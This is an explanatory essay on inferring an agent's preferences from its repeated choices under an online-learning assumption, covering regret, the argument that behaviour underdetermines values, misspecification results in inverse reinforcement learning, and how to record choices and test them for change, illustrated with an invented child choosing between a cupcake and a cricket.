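# Inferring preferences from repeated choices by assuming that the agent learns

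## What is inferred, from what, and on which assumption

Preference inference is the task of working out what an agent wants from the choices it makes. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The observer sees the agent's choices but not its payoffs, the numbers that measure how good each outcome is for the agent. Economists try to infer the preferences of shoppers, and companies try to infer those of their customers. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of the task inverse reinforcement learning, and they often work on it to find out what people want.

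To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, an observer has to assume something about how the preferences lead to the choices. A strong assumption is that the agent always does what is best for it. A much weaker one is that the agent learns, so that its choices serve its preferences better as it repeatedly faces the same situation, with the same options and (as far as the observer can tell) the same consequences. This weaker assumption is called the online learning assumption, after the computer science term "online learning", which describes a learner that has to act while the data are still coming in.

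When the agent chooses between two options, the observer tries to infer the payoff gap, which is the difference in payoff between them. The observer first needs to find out which option is worth more to the agent, and then how much more, which is harder.

### An agent that never errs

Classical revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, assumes that an agent always picks its best available option. So if the agent takes one option when another is available, the one it took is at least as good for it as the other. The usual setting is a market. In the version studied in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012), the agent faces new prices and a new budget every day and buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford.

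Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a shopper with 6 to spend buys two loaves and two cheeses. Four loaves and one cheese would also have cost 6, so the shopper must like the first bundle at least as well as the second. The next day bread costs 2, cheese costs 1, and the shopper spends 9 on four loaves and one cheese. The same money would have bought two loaves and five cheeses, which is the first day's bundle plus three cheeses. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of bundles is consistent with both choices.

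So the classical assumption has the merit of being testable. But when it fails, the observer learns only that the shopper did not always pick the best bundle, and cannot tell from the theory on which of the two days the shopper chose wrongly.

Later researchers looked for a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a payoff) that predicts future purchases accurately. A function that explains every past purchase can still predict the next one badly, as Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021) point out in their review of the field in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*. Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that the number of observations needed to find an accurate function grows only polynomially for two classes of agent, one of which is the class whose valuation is linear in the goods. They assume throughout that the agent is perfectly rational.

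### One choice by an agent that can err

A small child is offered a cupcake and a cricket, and puts the cricket in its mouth. The child may like crickets, but it may also never have tasted either food, or have grabbed whichever was nearer.

How much a choice reveals about the child's preference depends on the child's competence. Suppose the child takes the food it prefers with probability *p*, whichever food that is, and the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely. After seeing the child take a cricket once, the observer should believe with probability *p* that the child prefers crickets. The classical assumption sets *p* to 1, so a single choice settles the question. At 0.6 the choice is weak evidence, and at 0.5 it is no evidence. Below 0.5, which could happen if the boxes are closed and the child has mixed them up, taking the cricket is evidence that the child prefers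 the cupcake.

Watching for longer does not help the observer tell which snack the child prefers if *p* stays the same. After fifty choices, the observer could estimate how often the child takes the cupcake, but a child who takes it 80% of the time might prefer cupcakes and have a *p* of 0.8, or prefer crickets and have a *p* of 0.2.

In October 2017, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, generalised this kind of difficulty in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argued that without strong assumptions about an agent's rationality, its behaviour is compatible with any values. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalised the argument in the paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

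A commenter on Armstrong's post tried to find a case where the inference was plainly possible, and proposed a tournament of a hundred chess programs with different aims. Some would try to win with both bishops still on the board, others to capture the opponent's queen, and a good player would benefit from guessing which kind of opponent it had. Armstrong answered that the example supported him, because a program that keeps its bishops may have that as its aim, or it may aim to win but overvalue bishops because it is badly written.

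### An agent that learns

In another comment in the same thread, the commenter conceded that even one move from the end of a chess game, any move might be a blunder by a program too weak to see what came next, so an observer could not assume any fixed level of competence. The commenter proposed assuming "online learning" instead. The conclusions would always be tentative, but the commenter considered this assumption "more likely to be usefully true of humans" than full rationality.

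The example of the child with the cupcake and the cricket comes from this comment. A child whose stomach is rumbling looks at both foods, which shows that it could know it has a choice, so the observer can count the trial. The child eats the cricket and cries, but none of this is evidence of preference yet, not even the crying. By the fiftieth repetition, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles afterwards. The observer only then concludes that the child prefers something about choosing the cupcake, or something it expects to follow from that choice. The observer can now interpret the tears and the smile too, because the tears followed the choice that became rare and the smile followed the one that became common.

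The inferred preference is for the choice together with whatever the child thinks it leads to. A child who takes the cupcake because a parent claps each time would make the same choices in the fifty trials as a child who likes sugar.

The comment gives only the number of trials, fifty, so the following record is invented. In five successive blocks of ten trials, the child takes the cupcake 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10 times, for a total of 40 cupcakes and 10 crickets. The last cricket is in the third block.

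### Regret

To say how well an agent has done over a run of trials, the theory of online learning uses a quantity called regret. The word is technical and has nothing to do with the crying. Regret is what the best single option, chosen every time, would have earned, minus what the agent did earn:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials, $a_t$ is the option the agent chose on trial $t$, and $u_t(a)$ is the payoff option $a$ would have given on that trial. A low-regret agent is one whose average regret per trial, $R_T/T$, is small and shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The usual term in the literature is "no-regret".

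The observer cannot compute the child's actual regret, because the payoffs are hidden, but can compute what it would be under each hypothesis about the payoffs. If the cupcake is worth $d$ more than the cricket on every trial, the best single option is the cupcake, each of the ten crickets the child ate adds $d$ to the regret, and the total is $10d$. If the cupcake is instead worth $d$ less, the child should have eaten the cricket on all fifty trials, each of the forty cupcakes adds $d$, and the total is $40d$.

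| Trials | Cupcakes taken | Crickets taken | Regret so far if the cupcake is worth *d* more | Regret so far if the cupcake is worth *d* less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | 6 | 6*d* | 4*d* |
| 11–20 | 7 | 3 | 9*d* | 11*d* |
| 21–30 | 9 | 1 | 10*d* | 20*d* |
| 31–40 | 10 | 0 | 10*d* | 30*d* |
| 41–50 | 10 | 0 | 10*d* | 40*d* |

If the child does prefer cupcakes, the regrets after the first ten trials favour the wrong conclusion, because regret is 6*d* on the hypothesis that the cupcake is better and only 4*d* on the opposite hypothesis. In the second block of ten, the two figures are reversed. From the third block on, regret stops growing on the hypothesis that the cupcake is better, and the average per trial falls from 0.6*d* in the first block to 0.2*d* over all fifty trials. On the opposite hypothesis the average rises from 0.4*d* to 0.8*d*, so the child's choices would have to be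 getting worse with experience.

The definition measures regret against the best *single* option, which is a forgiving standard. If the child tired of cupcakes every few trials, so that the payoffs moved back and forth, it could get a higher total payoff by switching at the right moments than by always choosing either food, and its regret would be negative. When the payoffs are fixed, as in the example, no strategy can do better than the best single option.

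Even a simple rule called Hedge can achieve low regret. The agent gives each option a weight, chooses options with probability proportional to their weights, and after every trial multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the option's payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent learns after each trial what every option would have paid, then a suitably tuned Hedge has an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$ over $T$ trials with $K$ options. For two foods and fifty trials, that is about 4.2. The bound grows with the square root of $T$, so the bound on average regret per trial falls towards zero as $T$ increases. It holds for any sequence of payoffs, even one picked by an adversary. The essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* relies on this generality when it uses online learning to answer the charge that frequentist statistics needs strong modelling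 assumptions.

The invented child does worse than Hedge. If the payoff gap $d$ is 1, the largest the scale permits, the child's regret is 10. But the child has less information than Hedge, which sees the payoffs of both foods each day, while the child learns only about the one it eats.

### Low regret or improvement

"The agent learns" can mean that the agent's total regret over the whole record is low, or that its choices improve, which implies that the agent prefers whichever choices become more common. These two meanings can lead the observer to infer different preferences. In the comment on Armstrong's post, the phrase "regret of poorly chosen options" fits the first meaning, but the story about the child fits the second, because it depends on an action that goes from rare to common.

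For the record of 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10 the difference does not matter, because the cupcake wins either way. It matters for other records that a child might produce:

| Cupcakes per block of ten | Total regret if the cupcake is worth *d* more | Total regret if the cupcake is worth *d* less | Preferred food, if regret is low | Preferred food, if choices improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 10*d* | 40*d* | cupcake | cupcake |
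| 10, 10, 9, 7, 4 | 10*d* | 40*d* | cupcake | cricket |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 50*d* | cupcake | no answer |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40*d* | 10*d* | cricket | cupcake |

Total regret depends only on how often the child took each food, so reversing the original record doesn't change it. An observer who looks for improvement uses only the order of the choices. If cupcakes are better, the child who takes fifty in a row has no regret, but this observer can infer nothing from the child's choices because they never change. The child may have learned before the observer arrived, or may have a habit.

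The last row shows a slow learner. Going by the count alone, the child seems to prefer crickets. If the child kept adding one cupcake per block until it took ten out of ten, the totals would be equal after 110 trials and only then favour the cupcake. Low regret is therefore a poor assumption when the record ends before the agent has finished learning, while improvement is a poor assumption when the record begins after that point. The improvement assumption also attributes the whole of a trend to preference, even though trends can have causes other than learning.

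Assuming low regret also doesn't rule out the unexpected preference altogether, but it limits how large that preference can be. If $d$ is tiny, so is $40d$, and a child who very slightly prefers crickets could take forty cupcakes with almost no regret.

Even the technical name, "on-line learning", can have both meanings. *Low-Regret Learning*, a set of notes on the literature, objects to using it for the study of low regret, because a learner could take in its data piece by piece and aim at something else, such as low risk (a small expected loss). The low-regret meaning is older. In the 1950s, game theorists were already studying players whose average regret goes to zero, and econometricians had used low regret to infer bidders' valuations from auction bids before the LessWrong thread began. The comment mentions neither, and its version seems to be independent of both.

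### When the observer is the one who learns

A good deal of research that uses the terms "online learning", "regret" and "revealed preferences" together studies a different problem, in which the observer learns and the agent has nothing left to learn.

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's paper is a clear case. One of their examples is a streaming platform that suggests videos to a user and tracks which ones the user watches or likes. The platform keeps an estimate $\theta_t$ of the hidden parameter in the user's utility function, revises it after every observation, and incurs a loss $\ell_t(\theta_t)$ that depends on how badly the estimate fits what the user did. Its regret is

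$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) \;-\; \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta)$$

or the total loss from the platform's successive estimates, minus the loss from the best fixed estimate in hindsight. The subtraction has the same form as the one for the child, with losses in place of payoffs. But it grades the platform's guesses. The user's choices need no grading, because each of them solves the user's own problem exactly. The paper does allow for noise, but the noise enters when the platform observes the choice, and the user's skill is perfect from the first video on. Anyone who wants to borrow a theorem from this literature should therefore check whose regret it bounds. A platform with low regret has a good record of estimates, which is no evidence that the user was ever learning.

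An observer who mixes up the two problems will misread the child's fifty trials. If the observer assumes that every choice is optimal and free of noise, the ten times the child chose the cricket over the cupcake imply that the cricket is at least as good, and the forty times it chose the cupcake imply the reverse. The only payoff gap that fits both is zero. Even a single cricket choice in the first block would lead to the same conclusion despite the forty cupcake choices, however long ago the child made it.

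## Why some assumption about the agent is unavoidable

An observer who stops assuming that every choice is optimal must make another assumption instead. Armstrong argues for this in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, starting with a machine so simple that the observer can know everything about it.

A machine called H keeps pressing button B(0). If someone else presses button X, H switches to B(1), and another press switches it back. This is H's whole program. H may want B(0) pressed, in which case pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. Or it may want B(1) pressed, in which case pressing X is like freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, in which case H acts rationally throughout. An observer who has read the whole program still can't tell which of these is right.

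One reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, and that nobody asks what the pen prefers. Armstrong replied that many human values are like H's, because random considerations sway them and people aren't sure which ones are relevant.

### Two unknowns and one behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong divide an agent into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives the payoff of each action in each circumstance. The planner $p$, which includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise, so watching for longer cannot help.

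Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the theorem matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who showed that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst possible.

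When many theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore ask whether simplicity picks out the right planner and reward function. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Given any pair that fits, a short program can run the planner on the reward function to get $\pi$, and a few more lines can then turn $\pi$ into any of these pairs:

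- **Indifferent:** the planner always produces $\pi$, and every action has a payoff of 0.
- **Fully rational:** the planner takes the action with the highest immediate payoff, which is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- **Fully anti-rational:** the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate payoff, which is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

So all of these pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the pair a sensible person would accept is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

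The argument also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's argument in a series on learning human values, still considers the proof suggestive, but adds that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the ways machine learning researchers favour simple models.

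Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, the observer can reverse the sign of every payoff and use a planner that treats each payoff as its negative. This new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is about two minus signs longer. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible preference from its exact opposite.

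### The child that learns in reverse

Assuming that the child learns does not solve this problem, even though the child who went from 4 cupcakes in ten trials to 10 in ten is clearly getting better at something. A planner can learn too, and the observer can reverse the sign of a planner that learns just as it can with any other planner.

Suppose the child uses Hedge, and after every trial multiplies the weight of each food by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the food's payoff and $\eta$ is a positive learning rate. A second child has the opposite tastes, so its payoff for each food is $-u$, but its learning rate is $-\eta$, so it learns to choose the foods it dislikes. Because $e^{(-\eta)(-u)} = e^{\eta u}$, both children have the same weights on every trial. Both move towards cupcakes at the same speed, so we could not distinguish them even after five thousand trials.

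The child's smile doesn't settle the question either. The observer took the smile as a sign of pleasure only because it followed the choice that became common. If the child learns in reverse, that choice is the food it dislikes, and the child smiles after eating it.

Looking inside the child's head might help, but only if the observer knew what the signals meant. Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her payoffs in one case are the exact negative of those in the other. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the variable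 names mean what they appear to mean.

The table gives the regret for five explanations of the child's fifty trials, which contained 40 cupcakes and 10 crickets. The payoff gap is 1 except for the indifferent child.

| Explanation | Regret over fifty trials |
|---|---|
| The child prefers cupcakes and learns to get what it likes | 10 |
| The child prefers crickets and learns to get what it dislikes | 40 |
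| The child is fully rational, and on each trial wanted the food it took | −10 |
| The child is fully anti-rational, and on each trial wanted the other food | 40 |
| The child is indifferent between the foods | 0 |

The fully rational child earns 50. Always eating cupcakes would have earned it only 40, so its regret is negative. The fully anti-rational child earns −50, but could have earned −10 by always eating crickets.

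An observer who assumes low regret can reject both explanations with a regret of 40. But the fully rational child, whose tastes changed along with its choices, has low regret too. To reject that explanation, the observer also has to assume that payoffs stay the same from trial to trial. The indifferent child, who might have come to take cupcakes out of habit, has no regret because both foods are worth the same to it. To reject that explanation, the observer has to assume that the child cares which food it gets.

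Even the child that learns in reverse is ruled out only by assumption. A regret of 40 conflicts with the learning assumption, but not with anything the observer saw. The learning assumption is therefore consistent with Armstrong's argument, and is an example of what he and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can deduce from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of these, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

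### Is the stipulation acceptable?

In the comments on the repost, one reader argued that assumptions of this kind are easy to find. He had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich. If he were anti-rational, this would mean he had wanted to stab himself, and he thought that was enough to reject the theory. Armstrong agreed that any particular theory is easy to reject, with at most one bit of information, but said that a huge number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The reader replied that his test removed large parts of the space of theories at once. They did not settle whether a few such tests would be enough to find a reasonable reward function.

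In the fifty trials, though, the observer only wants to know which of two foods the child prefers, so one bit is most of what the observer needs. Assuming that the child doesn't learn in reverse supplies exactly that bit. The same assumption applies to every later pair of foods, so the observer doesn't have to make a new one each time. This is the best argument for the assumption, and it is a good one for a child choosing snacks.

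Another reader tried to justify a similar assumption from biology, arguing that damage to a person makes mistakes more frequent and reduces evolutionary fitness. An animal that learned to seek what harmed it would indeed not survive long. But this argument supports the stipulation only if the animal wants what is good for its fitness, and Mindermann and Armstrong reject the idea that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

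The best argument against the stipulation is that some people do seem to learn in reverse, at least in part of their lives. The post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists human irrationalities that are hard to describe as a true preference plus noise, including addiction. Addicts may say they want to continue, and act accordingly, although before they became addicted they might have said they never wanted to start. In a record of their choices, the drug would go from rare to common, just as the cupcake did. An observer who assumes learning would conclude that they prefer the drug, and someone who acted on this conclusion would give them more of it. The list also includes procrastination, which people can practise for decades without coming to prefer it.

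Both arguments can hold, but for different choices. The stipulation is most plausible when the agent quickly feels the consequences of a choice, as with the taste of food. It is much less plausible when the harms come years later or when the choice itself changes what the agent wants.

### Stronger and weaker assumptions

If the observer has to assume something about the agent, a weaker assumption is less likely to be false. Perfect optimality is the strongest of the usual assumptions. With fixed payoffs, it requires the agent to have zero regret on every trial.

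When the payoff also depends on what other agents do, economists often assume a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With one player, this is the same as assuming optimality. With several, there may be many equilibria, and the observer also has to decide which one the players have reached. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, doubt that people can be expected to reach a mathematically defined equilibrium. Following Nekipelov and colleagues (2015), they argue for assuming low regret instead, because it is a strictly weaker assumption.

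Assuming that players have low regret is weaker than assuming that they play an equilibrium, because players who repeat an equilibrium of a single round must have low regret. In equilibrium, every option a player uses is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no single option could be expected to earn more. Over many rounds luck averages out, and average regret goes to zero. The same is true of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which are looser kinds of equilibrium where a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can coordinate the players' choices.

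Low regret does not imply a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors cycle repeatedly through the six results that are not ties. In each cycle, each player wins three rounds and loses three, for a total of zero, and faces rock, paper and scissors twice each. Always playing any one move would have won two rounds, lost two and tied two, for the same total, so neither player has any regret. But in the Nash equilibrium both players choose at random and independently, and a third of the rounds are ties on average. An observer would therefore be right to assume that these players have low regret but wrong to assume that they are in equilibrium.

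Nisan and Noti warn that low regret is still a "far from trivial" assumption. The players have to be clever enough, and know enough, to learn which options serve them well, but not so clever and cooperative that they use threats to control each other's choices. Suppose two shops each earn 3 a day when both keep prices high and 1 when both cut them, while a shop that cuts alone earns 5. For fifty days both keep prices high, because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. The calculation of regret holds the rival's prices fixed, so always cutting would have earned a shop 250 instead of 150. Its regret is therefore 100 and grows by 2 a day. An observer who assumed low regret would infer that undercutting a rival is worth hardly more than 3 to a shop, when it is worth 5. The rule that equilibrium implies low regret does not cover these shops, because they are in an equilibrium of the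 whole repeated game but not of a single day.

Under the Boltzmann choice model, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the payoff and $\beta$ is the precision, so it takes better options more often and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The model is weaker than optimality, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows. It is also popular, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes it as the structural model common to inverse reinforcement learning and the branch of economics that studies sequences of discrete choices. To identify a single reward function, the observer still needs a further assumption, such as a fixed payoff for one reference action in each state. For the child, this could mean setting the cricket's payoff to 0.

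Neither Boltzmann choice with a constant precision nor low regret implies the other. An agent that always has an 80% chance of taking its preferred food fits the Boltzmann model, but its average regret stays at $0.2d$. The child in the example has low regret but doesn't fit the model. If its probability of taking the cupcake had been 0.8 throughout, the chance of four or fewer cupcakes in the first ten trials would have been about 0.6%. Boltzmann choice specifies exactly how often the agent errs, so the observer can use it to infer the size of the payoff gap in units of $1/\beta$. Low regret is less specific, so the observer learns less from it and may not be able to determine the payoffs of rejected options.

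### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

Any assumption the observer makes about the agent will be at least a little wrong, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by letting the observer assume one planner while the agent uses another. An observer who assumes optimality can't tolerate any error. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice still finds the agent's best option as long as the agent takes every option sometimes and the best one most often. But to recover the full ranking of possible behaviours, this observer has to be right about everything except the precision.

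Suppose a child with three foods takes the cupcake 60% of the time, the cricket 30% and an apple 10%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice ranks the foods in that order. If the child is only guaranteed to take its favourite most often, the observer is right that the cupcake is the favourite, but the child may like apples more than crickets and take crickets more often because they are nearer. The result does not cover a child that learns in reverse, because that child ends up taking its favourite least often.

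In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if behaviour depends continuously on payoffs, as in Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small difference in behaviour can correspond to an error close to 1 in the inferred reward function. On their scale, the error is 0 when the inferred function ranks all behaviours correctly and 1 when it ranks them in reverse.

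The example of the child shows how this can happen. With a precision of 1, a child who values cupcakes 0.01 more than the alternative takes them 50.25% of the time, and a child who values them 0.01 less takes them 49.75% of the time. The children have opposite preferences but behave almost identically. However, a child loses only 0.01 in value per trial if we confuse the two, so the theorem is less worrying in this example than it sounds.

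Errors about the agent's circumstances can be worse. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models, an observer who is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts later payoffs, or about what its actions lead to, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. At an error of 0.5, the inferred reward function is nearly unrelated to the true one. The result about discounting doesn't apply if the agent's actions have no effect on which situation comes next. This is true of a child who will face the same two foods tomorrow whatever it eats today, which is a strong reason to begin with a recurring situation. But the result does apply if a day of cupcakes leaves the child less hungry for the next trial.

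Both papers model behaviour as fixed, so neither measures how far a slightly wrong theory of *learning* would mislead an observer. Such a theory can clearly mislead, since counting the slow learner's choices suggested a preference for crickets.

The agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from reward functions to world models, which include the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. It examines which actions in a new situation are consistent with everything the observer has seen. For example, the child who takes cupcakes for the applause might stop once the parent leaves the room, while the one who likes sugar would carry on.

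A practical remedy is to watch the agent in tasks where the observer already knows the payoffs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends this because inferences from behaviour can be "highly brittle" when the model of the agent is wrong. It cites Milliken and Hollinger (2017), who estimated people's skill at a driving task using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. The child's observer could offer a choice between a warm bath and a freezing one. If the child comes to choose the warm bath, it probably doesn't learn in reverse, at least about baths. The observer still assumes, without evidence from the child's choices, that children dislike freezing baths, but few people would dispute that.

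## Recording repeated choices and checking that learning took place

Before relying on the assumption that the agent learns, the observer needs a record of the agent's choices and some evidence that they changed with experience. Poor record-keeping can produce a convincing learning curve for an agent that learned nothing.

### Which occasions are the same situation

No two snack times are identical, so the observer has to decide which differences to ignore when treating them as the same situation.

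An observer who groups occasions too broadly may see learning where there is none. Suppose a child always takes the cupcake before lunch and the cricket after it. If 9 of the first 20 trials fall after lunch and all of the last 20 fall before it, the child takes 11 cupcakes in the first 20 trials and 20 in the last 20. These counts match the fifty-trial record, but here only the timing of the trials changed. Broad grouping can also hide learning. If half the trials fall before lunch and half after, a child who gradually learns to take cupcakes before lunch and crickets after it may take equal numbers of each throughout.

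If the observer groups trials too narrowly, each group has too few trials to show whether the child learned. Suppose the child has one trial every weekday and the observer treats Mondays as a separate situation. There are then four Mondays in the first 20 trials and four in the last 20. The child might take the cupcake on two of the first four Mondays and on all of the last four, but that change could easily be luck. In the extreme case, every trial is its own situation and nothing repeats, so the observer can again explain the choices by assuming a fully rational child who wanted whatever it took each time.

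A difference between occasions is worth keeping if it could change the payoffs and the agent could notice it. Examples are hunger and a parent in the room who might clap. The observer should decide how to group the choices before looking at them, since someone who tries enough groupings afterwards will probably find one that shows a trend.

### What counts as a choice

The agent also has to be able to notice every option and actually choose between them. Infants, for example, may reach to one side out of habit. In *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, half of the infants took graham crackers and half took green beans, but the beans were on the infant's right in all but two cases, so a child who took them might just have been reaching right. The researchers could check this because the infants had also made repeated choices in another task.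 Of the 18 infants who had chosen the same side at least four times out of five in that task, only seven took the food on that side. A side habit therefore probably doesn't explain the food choices, although 18 infants is a small sample. Swapping the sides from trial to trial would have avoided the problem.

Clara Davis, a Chicago paediatrician who let newly weaned infants choose their own food in the late 1920s, had a strict rule for what counted as a choice. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Here’s What Happened When a Doctor Fed Infants Whatever They Wanted* (2016), the nurse sat still with a spoon until the infant reached for a dish or pointed to it. She then filled the spoon, but gave the infant the food only if it opened its mouth, so reaching or pointing alone did not count as a choice. Nurses were not allowed to comment on what the infant chose.

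Adults can also decline to choose, though experimenters often don't let them. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, and let them click "I'm not choosing now". Clicking it cost them half a pound or half a euro if that menu later came up for payment. People declined 486 times in 23,100 decisions, including 192 times at a single menu, where the two lotteries had the same expected value and awkward probabilities such as 62.5%. If the experimenters had forced a choice, they would have recorded all 192 decisions as preferences.

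The observer should record every refusal separately from the cupcake and cricket choices. Checking when the refusals happen also helps. If a child who used to take the cricket on some days starts refusing both foods on those days, the cupcake's share of the foods taken rises even though the child takes no more cupcakes than before.

### Keeping the order

Economists usually summarise choices as a list of menus with the option chosen from each, without the dates. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, show what this leaves out. In their examples, a traveller who has never eaten Indian food picks one dish at each of four meals. Here are two such travellers, whom we can call Anna and Ben:

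| Meal | Anna's menu | Anna takes | Ben's menu | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dahl, paneer, dosa | paneer | paneer, dosa | paneer |
| 2 | dahl, paneer | dahl | dahl, dosa | dahl |
| 3 | paneer, dosa | paneer | dahl, paneer, dosa | paneer |
| 4 | dahl, dosa | dahl | dahl, paneer | dahl |

Anna and Ben face the same four menus and take the same dish from each. Both take paneer over dahl when dosa is available and dahl over paneer when it isn't, so they look equally inconsistent if the order of their meals isn't recorded. Anna first tastes dahl when she takes it at her second meal, so she could be finding out whether she likes it. But Ben has already tasted both dishes when he takes paneer over dahl at his third meal and dahl over paneer at his fourth.

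In the simplest model that Ferreira and Gravel study, the agent either tries something new or takes the best of the options it has already tried. To test this model, the observer ignores the first time the agent tastes each dish and, in the remaining choices, compares only dishes the agent had already tasted. The choices fit the model if and only if these comparisons contain no contradiction, whether direct or in a circle through several dishes. Anna's choices meet this condition, but Ben's fail because they contain a direct contradiction.

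Ferreira and Gravel also consider an agent with expectations. A traveller who has read about the food might choose paneer, which she has tried, over dahl, which she hasn't, and then untried dahl over untried dosa. If she next chooses untried dosa over paneer, her choices form a cycle, although she never had to choose between two dishes she had tasted. The simplest model allows this, but the model with a prior ranking does not, so if the agent has expectations, even her choices of untried dishes are evidence. In other versions, the agent also knows which dishes will be offered again. It may then try a dish because knowing how it tastes will be useful, or avoid one for fear of being unable to resist it later. An observer should therefore record what the agent knew about later trials. Ferreira and Gravel say that very little experimental work compares these models.

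### Deciding how long learning may take

Ferreira and Gravel assume that an agent knows what it thinks of a dish after one taste. The child with the cupcake and the cricket clearly needed more. For its record to fit the model, it must have needed at least ten tastes of each food. When the child took its last cricket, it had already eaten nine crickets and at least eleven cupcakes. If nine tastes had been enough, it would already have known both foods, and choosing a cricket then would be inconsistent with choosing only cupcakes afterwards. If it needed ten, it got to know crickets only by eating that last one, and every choice it made after that was a cupcake.

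But the observer can't learn much from finding a number of tastes that fits the record. As Ferreira and Gravel point out, any record fits the theory if the agent is allowed enough tastes, so the number has to be fairly small for the theory to be refutable. To test the claim that children need ten tastes, the observer has to announce it before seeing the fifty trials, when the child could still prove it wrong by going back to crickets in the last twenty.

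The model also allows no slips once learning is over. A single cricket on trial 45 would be the child's eleventh and would refute the claim that ten tastes are enough, though it would raise the child's regret only from 10*d* to 11*d*. If an agent is occasionally careless, the observer should use the model to account for the order of choices, but not take every late contradiction as proof that nothing was learned.

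### Testing the record for a change

The child took the cupcake 11 times in the first 20 trials and 20 times in the last 20. Fisher's exact test is a way of working out how surprising this difference would be if the child's tendency to take cupcakes had never changed. Leaving out the middle ten trials, there are nine crickets in forty trials. If every arrangement of them were equally likely, the chance that all nine would fall in the first twenty is

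$$\binom{20}{9} \Big/ \binom{40}{9} \approx 0.0006$$

All nine falling in the last twenty would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least this extreme in either direction, is about 0.001. For Mondays alone, with two crickets in eight trials, the same calculation gives 0.43.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and a child's choices probably aren't. A child with no preference who never learns might pick a food at random at the start of each block of ten trials and stick with it for the whole block. Over two blocks, this child takes 0, 10 or 20 cupcakes. The counts for the first twenty and last twenty trials will differ with probability 5/8, and when they do, the *p*-value is below 0.001. So for most such children, the test would give apparently overwhelming evidence of a change.

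The child in the record mixed its choices in the first three blocks, so it can't be that repetitive. But suppose it has no preference and repeats its last choice three times out of four. Twenty trials then give about as much information about how often it takes cupcakes as seven independent trials would. Scaling the counts down accordingly, to 4 out of 7 and 7 out of 7, raises the *p*-value to about 0.19. This correction is rough, but it shows how much the original *p*-value depends on assuming that the trials are independent.

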